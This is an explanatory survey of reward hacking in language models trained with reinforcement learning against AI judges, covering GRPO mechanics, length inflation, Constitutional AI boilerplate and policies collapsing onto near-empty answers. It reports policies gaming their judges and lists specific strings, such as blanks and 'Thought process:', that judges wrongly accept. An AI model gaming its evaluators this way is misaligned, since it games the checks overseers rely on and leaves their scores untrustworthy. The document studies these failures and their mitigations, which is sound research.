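# Documented reward hacking when policies are trained against language-model judges

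## How a language model's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. The scorer can be a person, a computer program or a second language model. A language model used as a scorer is called a *judge*, though papers also use the terms verifier, grader and generative reward model. Its score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality that the developers want. A policy can learn to raise its score without improving that quality, which is called *reward hacking*.

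### Why researchers use judges

A program should usually do the scoring when it can. For a maths problem with a known answer, a rule-based checker extracts the policy's final answer and compares it with the key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers they passed were correct. But the checkers also rejected 14% of correct responses on average. Hand-written rules can miss that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, or that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same time. A language model given both answers can often identify such matches.

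A fixed rule can't grade open-ended work, because there is rarely one correct answer to compare against. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) notes that the quality of an explanation or a recommendation depends on factuality, relevance, completeness, organisation and style together. People can judge these qualities, but doing so is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses labels from a language model instead. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates that these labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, and reports little loss in quality. On summarisation, human raters preferred a policy trained on AI feedback to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human feedback, a difference that was not statistically significant.

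Developers knew early on that a policy can exploit a model more easily than a rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) with rule-based rewards wherever it could, because rules resist manipulation, and used a model-based reward for free-form answers and creative writing. For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it avoided neural reward models because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using rules for some tasks, a language model with a reference answer for others, and a reward model trained on human preferences for queries with no reference. The case for judges is that they can score tasks that rules cannot, though they also introduce their own errors.

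### One training step

Many of the documented cases use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO grades each response against other responses to the same prompt.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give a set-up small enough to follow by hand. At each step the training program draws 32 maths prompts. The policy writes eight responses to each, sampling at random so that the eight differ. The judge reads all 256 and returns a verdict on each one, which becomes a reward of 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". GRPO then converts the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ within each group of $G$ responses into *advantages*:

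$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Suppose that the judge accepts one response of the eight. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The accepted response gets an advantage of $0.875 / 0.331 \approx 2.65$, and each of the seven others gets $-0.125 / 0.331 \approx -0.38$. (Lyu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight and makes the figures 2.47 and −0.35.)

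For rewards of 0 and 1 there is a shortcut, which Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, write out. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of the group, an accepted response has the advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a rejected one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of eight that gives:

| Responses accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
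| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success among eight responses therefore counts seven times as much as each success in a group with only one failure. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

GRPO then assigns a response's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a fragment of one), whether or not that token contributed to the verdict. It changes the weights to make the tokens of accepted responses more probable and those of rejected responses less probable. Two mechanisms can limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability in an accepted response once it has grown by a set fraction, commonly a fifth, since the response was sampled. An optional *KL penalty* penalizes the policy for moving far from its starting distribution. DeepSeekMath's training included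 this penalty, but Lyu and colleagues trained without it. In the next step, the slightly altered policy answers new prompts. Lyu and colleagues repeat this process 300 times.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved for an idealised version of this loop that GRPO raises the policy's probability of success above that of the model it started from, where success means only receiving a reward of 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, draw the corollary that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including mistakes. In the earlier group of eight, the one accepted response would still have an advantage of 2.65 if it were wrong.

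### Four ways to put a judge in the loop

The material given to the judge varies considerably between experiments, so the kind of mistake a policy can exploit varies too.

**Preference labels for a reward model.** In what Lee and colleagues call canonical RLAIF, the judge reads a prompt with two candidate responses and indicates which is better. Lee and colleagues ran every pair twice, with the order swapped, because their judges tended to favour a response for its position. A separate reward model learns to predict these preferences and then supplies the rewards during reinforcement learning, so the judge does not score the policy's outputs at that stage. The judge can compare responses side by side, but typically only ones that the policy wrote before training began. As the policy changes, its outputs become less like the responses the reward model was trained on, and Lee and colleagues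 describe the reward model as going "stale".

**A direct score.** Lee and colleagues' remedy was to drop the reward model and have the judge rate each new response from 1 to 10. They average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, and rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. The judge now reads the policy's current outputs, one at a time, with the prompt and its scoring instructions. It has no answer key, so on a maths problem it must work out the solution or go by how convincing the response looks. Scores also bunch at the top. *LLM-as-a-Coach* points out that many satisfactory responses can share the maximum score while differing in ways that matter. Under GRPO, a group of eight responses that all score 10 produces no update.

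**Comparison with a reference answer.** The judge receives the question, the known correct answer and the policy's response, and outputs whether the response agrees with the reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a function that returns YES or NO, which training converts to 1 or 0. This looks much safer than having the judge solve the problem, because it only has to match two answers. However, the judge may see very little of the response. Lyu and colleagues give it only the contents of the policy's final answer box, or the last 1,000 characters of the response if the box is missing or empty.

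**A rubric.** For open-ended tasks, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria, which a language model had drafted from a reference answer. The judge marks each criterion $c_j$ as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weight $w_j$ at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. A rubric with one essential, two important and one optional criterion has a total weight of 2.7. A response that meets the essential criterion and one important one scores 1.7/2.7, or 0.63. A response that misses the essential criterion but meets all the others also scores 0.63. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls it compensation when easy points make up for a missed critical one. Gunjal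 and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which avoids the fixed weights. When the judge marks the items separately, it never rates the response as a whole, so a fault that no criterion covers doesn't lower the reward.

### When the score rises and quality does not

A false positive occurs when a judge accepts a wrong response, and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong responses of a given kind that the judge accepts. Both errors are bad for training, but one is much more dangerous than the other.

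Imagine a judge that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, at random. A wrong response earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8. Subtracting the group mean cancels what they have in common, and the remaining gap of 0.7 still pushes the policy towards correct answers, only more weakly. Policies can put up with a surprising amount of this. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the policy still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a maths benchmark, against 75.85% with clean rewards. (The tolerance isn't universal: in the same experiment a different model collapsed at 30%.)

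Random errors give the policy nothing to aim at. An error that depends on some feature of the response, such as its length, its tone or a particular phrase, does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by writing the judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

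Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term while average true quality stalls or falls. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any bias that applies equally to every response in a group, so only bias that differs within the group matters. If two responses are equally good but one contains a phrase that raises the judge's score, the phrase accounts for the whole difference in their rewards, apart from noise, and GRPO reinforces it exactly as it would reinforce better reasoning.

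The equation also explains why hacking is hard to spot from inside a training run. The log records only the sum, so a rising reward curve looks the same whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge's errors. To tell the two apart, researchers need a *gold evaluator*, which is a rule, a stronger model or a panel that measures quality but supplies no reward. Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, which agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses. No such rule exists for medical and scientific questions, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three leading models from different companies. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues rightly call the panel a stronger reference and not the ground truth.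 A gap between judge and panel is good evidence of hacking, but an error that both share will not show up as a gap.

Before training, most developers vet a judge by measuring its *static accuracy*, which is how often its verdicts are correct on a fixed set of outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with several candidates. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of rubric criteria, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The candidates also differed in the direction of their errors. Qwen3-30B-A3B credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 37% of all its medicine verdicts, and rejected one that the panel credited in only 1%.

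All of those figures come from responses by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Mahmoud and colleagues then used as their main policy, so they describe each judge at step zero. Each training step shifts the policy towards whatever scored well at the step before, and the judge ends up grading a different population of responses from the one it was tested on. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect the proxy to track quality early in training and then to fail as optimisation leads the policy to produce kinds of output that the evaluator has rarely met. This is a hypothesis, and the documented cases can be used to test whether a judge that is right about ordinary outputs stays right about the outputs that training selects for a high score.

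## Stock phrases and longer answers in early training from AI feedback

The first reports of policies exploiting AI feedback, from 2022 to early 2024, are now dated. Their models are several generations old, and developers no longer use AI mainly as a cheap source of preference labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the same judging methods were later used for large-scale evaluations and rubric-based rewards. None of the early papers set out to study reward hacking. They mention it in a paragraph of results, an appendix or a list of limitations, alongside training runs that mostly succeeded. The exploits are simple. The policy uses a comforting phrase that suits every prompt, or it gives longer answers.

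### Reassuring boilerplate in Constitutional AI

The AI company Anthropic wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful outputs. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model as the judge instead. A partly trained assistant wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The judge read the conversation, both responses and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. It then chose between the responses in a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it gave the two options became the label. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used that model's score as the reward.

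This policy was trained against a preference model distilled from the judge, rather than against the judge itself. Any exploit could come from the judge's errors, the preference model's imperfect imitation of the judge, or the human labels in that model's training data.

When training ran too long, the policy became overly harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or it added reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. In one printed example, when asked whether white people are superior to other races, the policy correctly answers no, then tells the questioner that they are valued and worthy exactly as they are. This probably happened because a kind sentence fits after any answer, so training can reinforce it a little on every harmful prompt, whereas a remark about one particular question is reinforced only when similar questions come up. Bai and colleagues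 give examples but no count, so the size of the effect is unknown. Crowdworkers still rated these policies as more harmless than ones trained on human feedback.

Models can also learn stock phrases from human feedback. Anthropic's previous assistant, trained on human labels, often gave canned replies like "I can't answer that" because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers.

Bai and colleagues made three changes that seemed to help, judging from the outputs. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive responses, used all 16 principles instead of one, and softened the judge's labels. When the judge answered A or B directly, its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and using them unchanged worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When it reasoned in writing first, it usually settled on one option, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Clamping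 these probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60% helped more. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

A preference model that fits a label of $p$ exactly scores the two responses $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ apart, so clamping a 99% label to 60% reduces the gap from 4.6 to 0.41. This preserves the judge's choice but keeps its overconfidence from producing a very large reward. Bai and colleagues also warn that preference-model scores become less calibrated at higher values, which is where reinforcement learning sends the policy.

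### Longer summaries from AI and human feedback

In their comparison of AI and human feedback, Lee and colleagues found that trained policies often ended summaries with superfluous full stops or spaces, which they described as "possibly due to 'reward hacking'". They removed these with a program before human raters saw the text. Several summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback also ended with "How do I get over this?" when the original post had asked no such question.

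The summaries also got longer, from an average of 132 characters for the starting model to 164 after AI feedback and 161 after human feedback. Raters may favour a summary just for being longer, so Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each human preference from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. They then used it to estimate the win rate between summaries of equal length.

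| Policy compared with the starting model | Win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, AI feedback through a reward model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, human feedback | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries, judge's 1–10 score as direct reward | 74% | 65% |
| Helpful dialogue, AI feedback through a reward model | 63% | 61% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so length accounts for more than half of the first two gains in summarisation, but for much less in dialogue. Correcting for length reduced the gains from human feedback as much as those from AI feedback, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to AI labels.

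Using the judge's score directly did not make things worse here. The fairest comparison is with a reward model trained on labels from a judge of the same size, which fell from 68% to 59%. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful improvement after Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

### A model that judged its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues removed the separate judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on human-written answers and on examples of how to grade answers. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response out of 5 three times. The researchers averaged each response's grades and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, unless the two tied.

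Yuan and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The judge's scores determine what training encourages, although this is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The new model then wrote and graded the data for the next round.

The average response grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 after one round of DPO and to 2,552 after two. Over the same rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 compares responses, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. Yuan and colleagues noted that length might be a factor but made no length-controlled comparison. They also listed as an open question whether reward hacking could happen in their framework.

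Their human evaluation is encouraging but small. Three of the authors, blind to which model wrote each response, compared responses to 50 prompts, and later rounds did better against the baseline. Scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.5 to 31.9, which may only mean that the training prompts had little to do with factual recall. Responses certainly grew longer, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that their true quality stalled or fell.

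The judge's static accuracy did not reveal the problem. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of held-out, human-written answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7% while the policy's responses more than doubled in length. The judge was less accurate at the top of its scale. When it gave an answer a perfect 5, people had ranked that answer first only 41% to 44% of the time. A random pick would have been ranked first about 35% of the time, because each prompt had fewer than three answers on average.

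*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up with the smaller Llama 3 8B, attributes the "length explosion" in self-rewarding training to the judge's bias towards long responses. In this study, the model also graded its own gradings and trained on the ones it preferred. By the second round it preferred the grading with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. After two rounds, the average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, even though the responses came from the same unchanged model.

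### How a slight preference becomes steady growth

Suppose that a judge, given two responses to one prompt, scores the longer one higher 56% of the time. For normally distributed scores and lengths, that corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2. Suppose too that the policy's responses average 1,000 characters, with a standard deviation of 250. Under best-and-worst-of-four selection, the following happens:

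1. The policy writes four responses, and the judge scores them. The top score of four lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean.
2. Because of the correlation, the winner is on average $0.2 \times 1.03 \times 250 \approx 51$ characters longer than a typical response. The loser is 51 characters shorter.
3. Training makes responses like the winners more likely and responses like the losers less likely. What makes the content better varies from prompt to prompt, but the gap of about 103 characters points the same way across thousands of pairs.
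4. The next round starts from the longer responses. The judge ranks these only against one another, so a length that stood out in the last round is now ordinary, and the longest response still has the edge.

If each round only raised the average length to that of the winning responses, and the spread in lengths grew in proportion, responses would lengthen by 5% a round and by about 65% over ten rounds. The self-rewarding model's responses lengthened much faster, by 42% in one round and 64% in the next. Its judge may have had a stronger bias toward length, and DPO also pushes the policy away from the losing responses, which were shorter.

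Padding is usually easier to produce than better content that could earn the same score. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that optimisation favours surface features like verbosity because the policy can produce them more easily than better reasoning.

A KL penalty limits the growth without removing the incentive. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that best balances reward against drift:

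$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 and weighted the reward by 0.95. If their direct judge gave the longer of two equally good summaries an extra 0.1, less than half a point on its ten-point scale, the exponent would be $0.095/0.05 = 1.9$. The ideal policy's odds of giving the longer summary rather than the shorter one would then be $e^{1.9} \approx 6.7$ times the starting policy's. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but the example shows that a small bias in the judge can produce a strong preference for longer summaries.

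The formula also helps explain why softer labels made the responses of Anthropic's policy less extreme, since dividing every reward by ten has the same effect as making the penalty ten times stronger. In self-rewarding training, the reference model changes each round, because every round starts from the model that the previous one produced.

### Whether longer answers are better answers

A judge that prefers longer answers may be right, because a longer answer can cover more cases and explain more steps, and people often like long answers too. Comparing answers of the same length tests this. When Lee and colleagues corrected for length, their policies still beat the starting model, though by a smaller margin, especially in summarisation. The policies had therefore learned to write summaries that were both longer and better.

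AlpacaEval later added a length-controlled win rate that uses a similar method. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and the benchmark averages the preferences after removing the effect of length. This adjustment raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge valued length more than people did.

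*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* provides a more direct test by repeating self-rewarding training with length under control. The method picks the shortest response whose score is close to the highest, rather than the highest-scoring one. If scores range from 3 to 5 and the tolerance is 10%, any response scoring at least 4.8 qualifies. The rejected response is the longest of those with scores near the lowest. The two experiments used different models, so their trends are comparable but their win rates are not.

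| Rounds of DPO | Length, no control | Win rate | Length, with control | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,092 | 9.9% | 1,943 | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 1,552 | 15.4% | 1,983 | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 2,552 | 20.4% | 1,940 | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| 3 | – | – | 1,967 | 34.6% | 34.9% |
| 4 | – | – | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |

The length-controlled win rate rose by ten points while length stayed almost flat, so self-judging evidently taught the model something besides length. In the fourth round, turning the length control off lengthened responses to 2,063 characters and raised the raw win rate to 36.1%, but the length-controlled rate fell to 34.7%. Setting the tolerance to 30% shortened responses to 1,806 characters and lowered the raw rate to 32.0%, while the length-controlled rate rose slightly to 35.8%. These differences are small, but the raw rate moved in the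 same direction as length both times, and the length-controlled rate did not.

Neither kind of correction is perfect. Lee and colleagues note that theirs assumes the regression has learned the true relation between length and preference. A regression can also subtract useful detail along with padding, because the two occur together. GPT-4 is still the grader in the AlpacaEval results, so any other bias it shares with the training judge, such as one towards self-praise, stays in the score.

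### Length growth and length penalties in 2025 and 2026

Length growth has outlasted the early set-ups, though it can be much milder. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on open-ended prompts with a larger Qwen model as judge. Average output, including the model's reasoning, rose from 3,792 tokens to 4,248 when the judge gave an overall score, and to 4,125 when it marked a rubric. That is growth of 12% and 9%. (Rubrics can also reward answers for packing in more claims, which total length doesn't capture.)

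The simplest remedy for longer answers, subtracting something from the reward for every extra token, has had mixed results. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that a length penalty and a length-regularised form of DPO shortened answers only to a limited extent over repeated rounds. Other methods make the adjustment relative. In *SERL* (2025), a model earns reward by winning comparisons that it judges itself, and shorter winners earn more, based on the ratio of the loser's length to the winner's. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty.

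Weng and colleagues identified a flaw in any method that puts length into the reward before the training algorithm compares responses. If a judge scores four responses 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, the mean is 0.73, so training would reinforce the last two. If the first two are short and receive a bonus of 0.10 each, the mean rises to 0.78. The two best responses are now below the mean, so training discourages them, although their own rewards have not changed.

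The danger is greatest when scores are close together, as a judge's graded scores often are. Weng and colleagues applied Li and colleagues' method to stored groups of responses and found that the method reversed the sign of 11.5% of advantages under a judge's overall score and 18.6% under a rubric. When they first converted the same scores to 0 or 1, the method reversed fewer than 1%.

Their alternative computes advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to positive-advantage responses that are shorter than the average of that set. The bonus shrinks when the responses in the set differ clearly in quality. Under the judge's overall score, this cut output by 29%, to 3,016 tokens, and kept 99.4% of the gain in benchmark scores. The trained policy wrote about a fifth less than the model it started from and still scored higher. This is the best evidence that judge-trained policies don't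 need the extra length, though GPT-4.1 graded two of the three benchmarks.

Removing one bias can also introduce another. *One Bias After Another (2026)* detects overcorrection in reward models that had been trained to have no length bias. Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens to the policy. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a reward model, not a prompted judge, and deducted 0, 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler mechanism may also contribute,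 since caveats take up tokens and dropping them reduces the penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to show that the method had removed a bias rather than moved it. They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it, even if the true quality of every response is known. A test must also include responses that the policy writes after training against the corrected reward.

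## Training that collapsed onto answers such as "Thought process:"

The early policies still answered the question, even if they padded the answer or added a kind word. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported a training run in which the policy stopped answering, even though the judge had the reference answer to every question.

### A policy that stopped after the opening line

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, from the same family but with ten times as many parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained the policy on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection of questions and answers from the web. They used REINFORCE, an older algorithm than GRPO, and sampled four responses to each question, with a small KL penalty.

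During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of cases, it wrote only "Thought Process:". Another 3% of responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step." These two openers and eleven similar ones made up 99.2% of the responses. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

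The policy found these phrases without being shown them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, describes them as particularly dangerous in reinforcement learning because a policy can discover them by itself. How this policy did so is partly guesswork. Step-by-step solutions often begin with a line like "Thought process:", so the policy probably only had to stop after that line in a few responses and have the judge accept them. An accepted opener receives the same reward as a full correct solution, and it works on nearly every question without the policy having to solve it.

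The KL penalty was far too weak to prevent this. Suppose the starting policy would write only "Thought Process:" once in a million responses. Moving from there to writing it every time produces a KL divergence of $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$. With the penalty's coefficient of 0.01, this lowers the reward by about 0.14, on a scale where an accepted response receives 1. The opener receives about 0.9, so the collapsed policy still scores about 0.76 after the penalty. An honest policy would score higher only if more than about 76% of its answers were accepted.

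### Ten near-empty answers

To test how general the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues gave ten existing judges ten strings, each as a complete answer to a question. Four were a blank, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The rest were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and rough equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The roughly 18,000 questions came from five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (competition problems), AIME (harder competition problems), and the multi-subject collections Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning. None of the strings contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

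The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate over all strings and benchmarks, its highest rate for any string on any benchmark, and its rate for one string on MATH. General-Verifier, Omni-Judge and Multi-sub RM are fine-tuned to check answers. The others are general-purpose models.

| Judge | Average | Worst case | "Thought process:" on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 88.7% |
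| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 55.2% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 10.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.3% |

A policy in training needs only one string that the judge accepts, so the low averages at the bottom of the table can hide an exploitable weakness. General-Verifier accepted "Solution" on 0.1% of AIME problems but "Thought process:" on 87%. OpenAI's o1 accepted almost nothing on AIME, yet it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 37.3% of GSM8K problems. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 4.7% on GSM8K but 25.6% on MATH, where it accepted a blank response more than half the time.

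Keeping a list of forbidden phrases wouldn't help much either. Zhao and colleagues looked for sentences similar in meaning to their openers, and GPT-4o accepted one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", on 50% of GSM8K problems.

Developers usually vet judges on ordinary responses, and that would not have revealed a problem with these ones. On 500 such responses, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that rewarded the collapsed policy, agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o scored only slightly higher, at 0.90, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers more than four times as often as GPT-4o did.

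All these judges are now at least a year old, and a newer one can be much harder to fool in this way. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepts essentially only one of 14 such strings, although some small older judges still often accept "Thought process:".

### Larger judges, reasoning judges and judges without the question

Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 as judges, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that false positives do not fall steadily with size. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but it was useless as a judge because its verdicts barely agreed with human ones (a kappa of 0.10). The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. The 8-billion and 70-billion Llama 3 models were about equally bad. Middle-sized judges were the best compromise among the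 Qwen models, but one family is weak evidence for a general rule.

Another option is to let the judge think. Zhao and colleagues asked four judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict (chain-of-thought prompting) and took the majority of five verdicts. They changed both things at once, so their results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of voting. Here are the average false-positive rates on the three maths benchmarks, first for an immediate verdict and then for reasoning with a vote:

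| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

The change made Qwen2.5-7B, one of the safer judges, much worse on easy problems but greatly improved Llama-3-8B on hard ones. It also cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the Multi-subject benchmark from 51.4% to 5.3%.

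Voting helps only when the voters make different mistakes, and five verdicts from the same model on the same empty answer are likely to contain the same mistake. Adding other models may not help much either. According to Gupta and Joshi, the errors of nine frontier judges were so correlated that their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

The most effective change to the prompt was to delete the question and show the judge only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate then fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for maths and advise caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. This limits the value of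 the change, since maths answers are also the ones that a rule can most often check without a judge.

### Repeated training against a binary judge

One collapsed run can't show how often this happens. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated a smaller experiment with ten random seeds. Their policy was the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and their judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which saw the reference answer and replied yes or no. They trained with GRPO on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per step, so that each run produced 8,000 outputs. A separate program counted false positives by looking for the reference answer in the policy's text. (This is a crude test, and Li and colleagues use its accuracy figures only to compare conditions.)

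A run counts as collapsed if it contains at least 200 false positives. Five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of the ten on GSM8K. Across all 20 runs, the judge accepted 13,190 wrong outputs, of which 88% were empty. The policy also used other tricks, such as producing text that resembled the stock instruction "You are a helpful assistant", which it did in more than 200 outputs on GSM8K.

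The problem was less uniform than these counts make it appear. Two hundred false positives are only 2.5% of a run's outputs. Two of the three collapsed GSM8K runs had 275 and 236, and their policies were still writing 30 to 40 words per response at the end. The third had 5,629, which is 43% of the total for all 20 runs, and its policy was writing nothing by the end. The five collapsed MATH runs were more consistent, with final responses averaging fewer than 30 words in each.

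In one MATH run that Li and colleagues describe in detail, the policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps. Its solutions then quickly became shorter, and by step 170 it was producing empty strings. Shortly before that, it wrote gibberish that repeated the programming term "AuthProvider" dozens of times, and the judge accepted some of this too.

The run had only 216 false positives in total. If the policy wrote blanks for the remaining 330 steps, it wrote more than 5,000 of them, and the judge must have rejected nearly all. Training may have left the policy writing blanks because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. Once the policy writes only blanks, a judge that gives the same verdict to the same text will accept or reject all four responses, so nothing pushes the policy back towards solving problems. The judge's errors may only have to lead the policy to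 write only blanks, without continuing to reward them.

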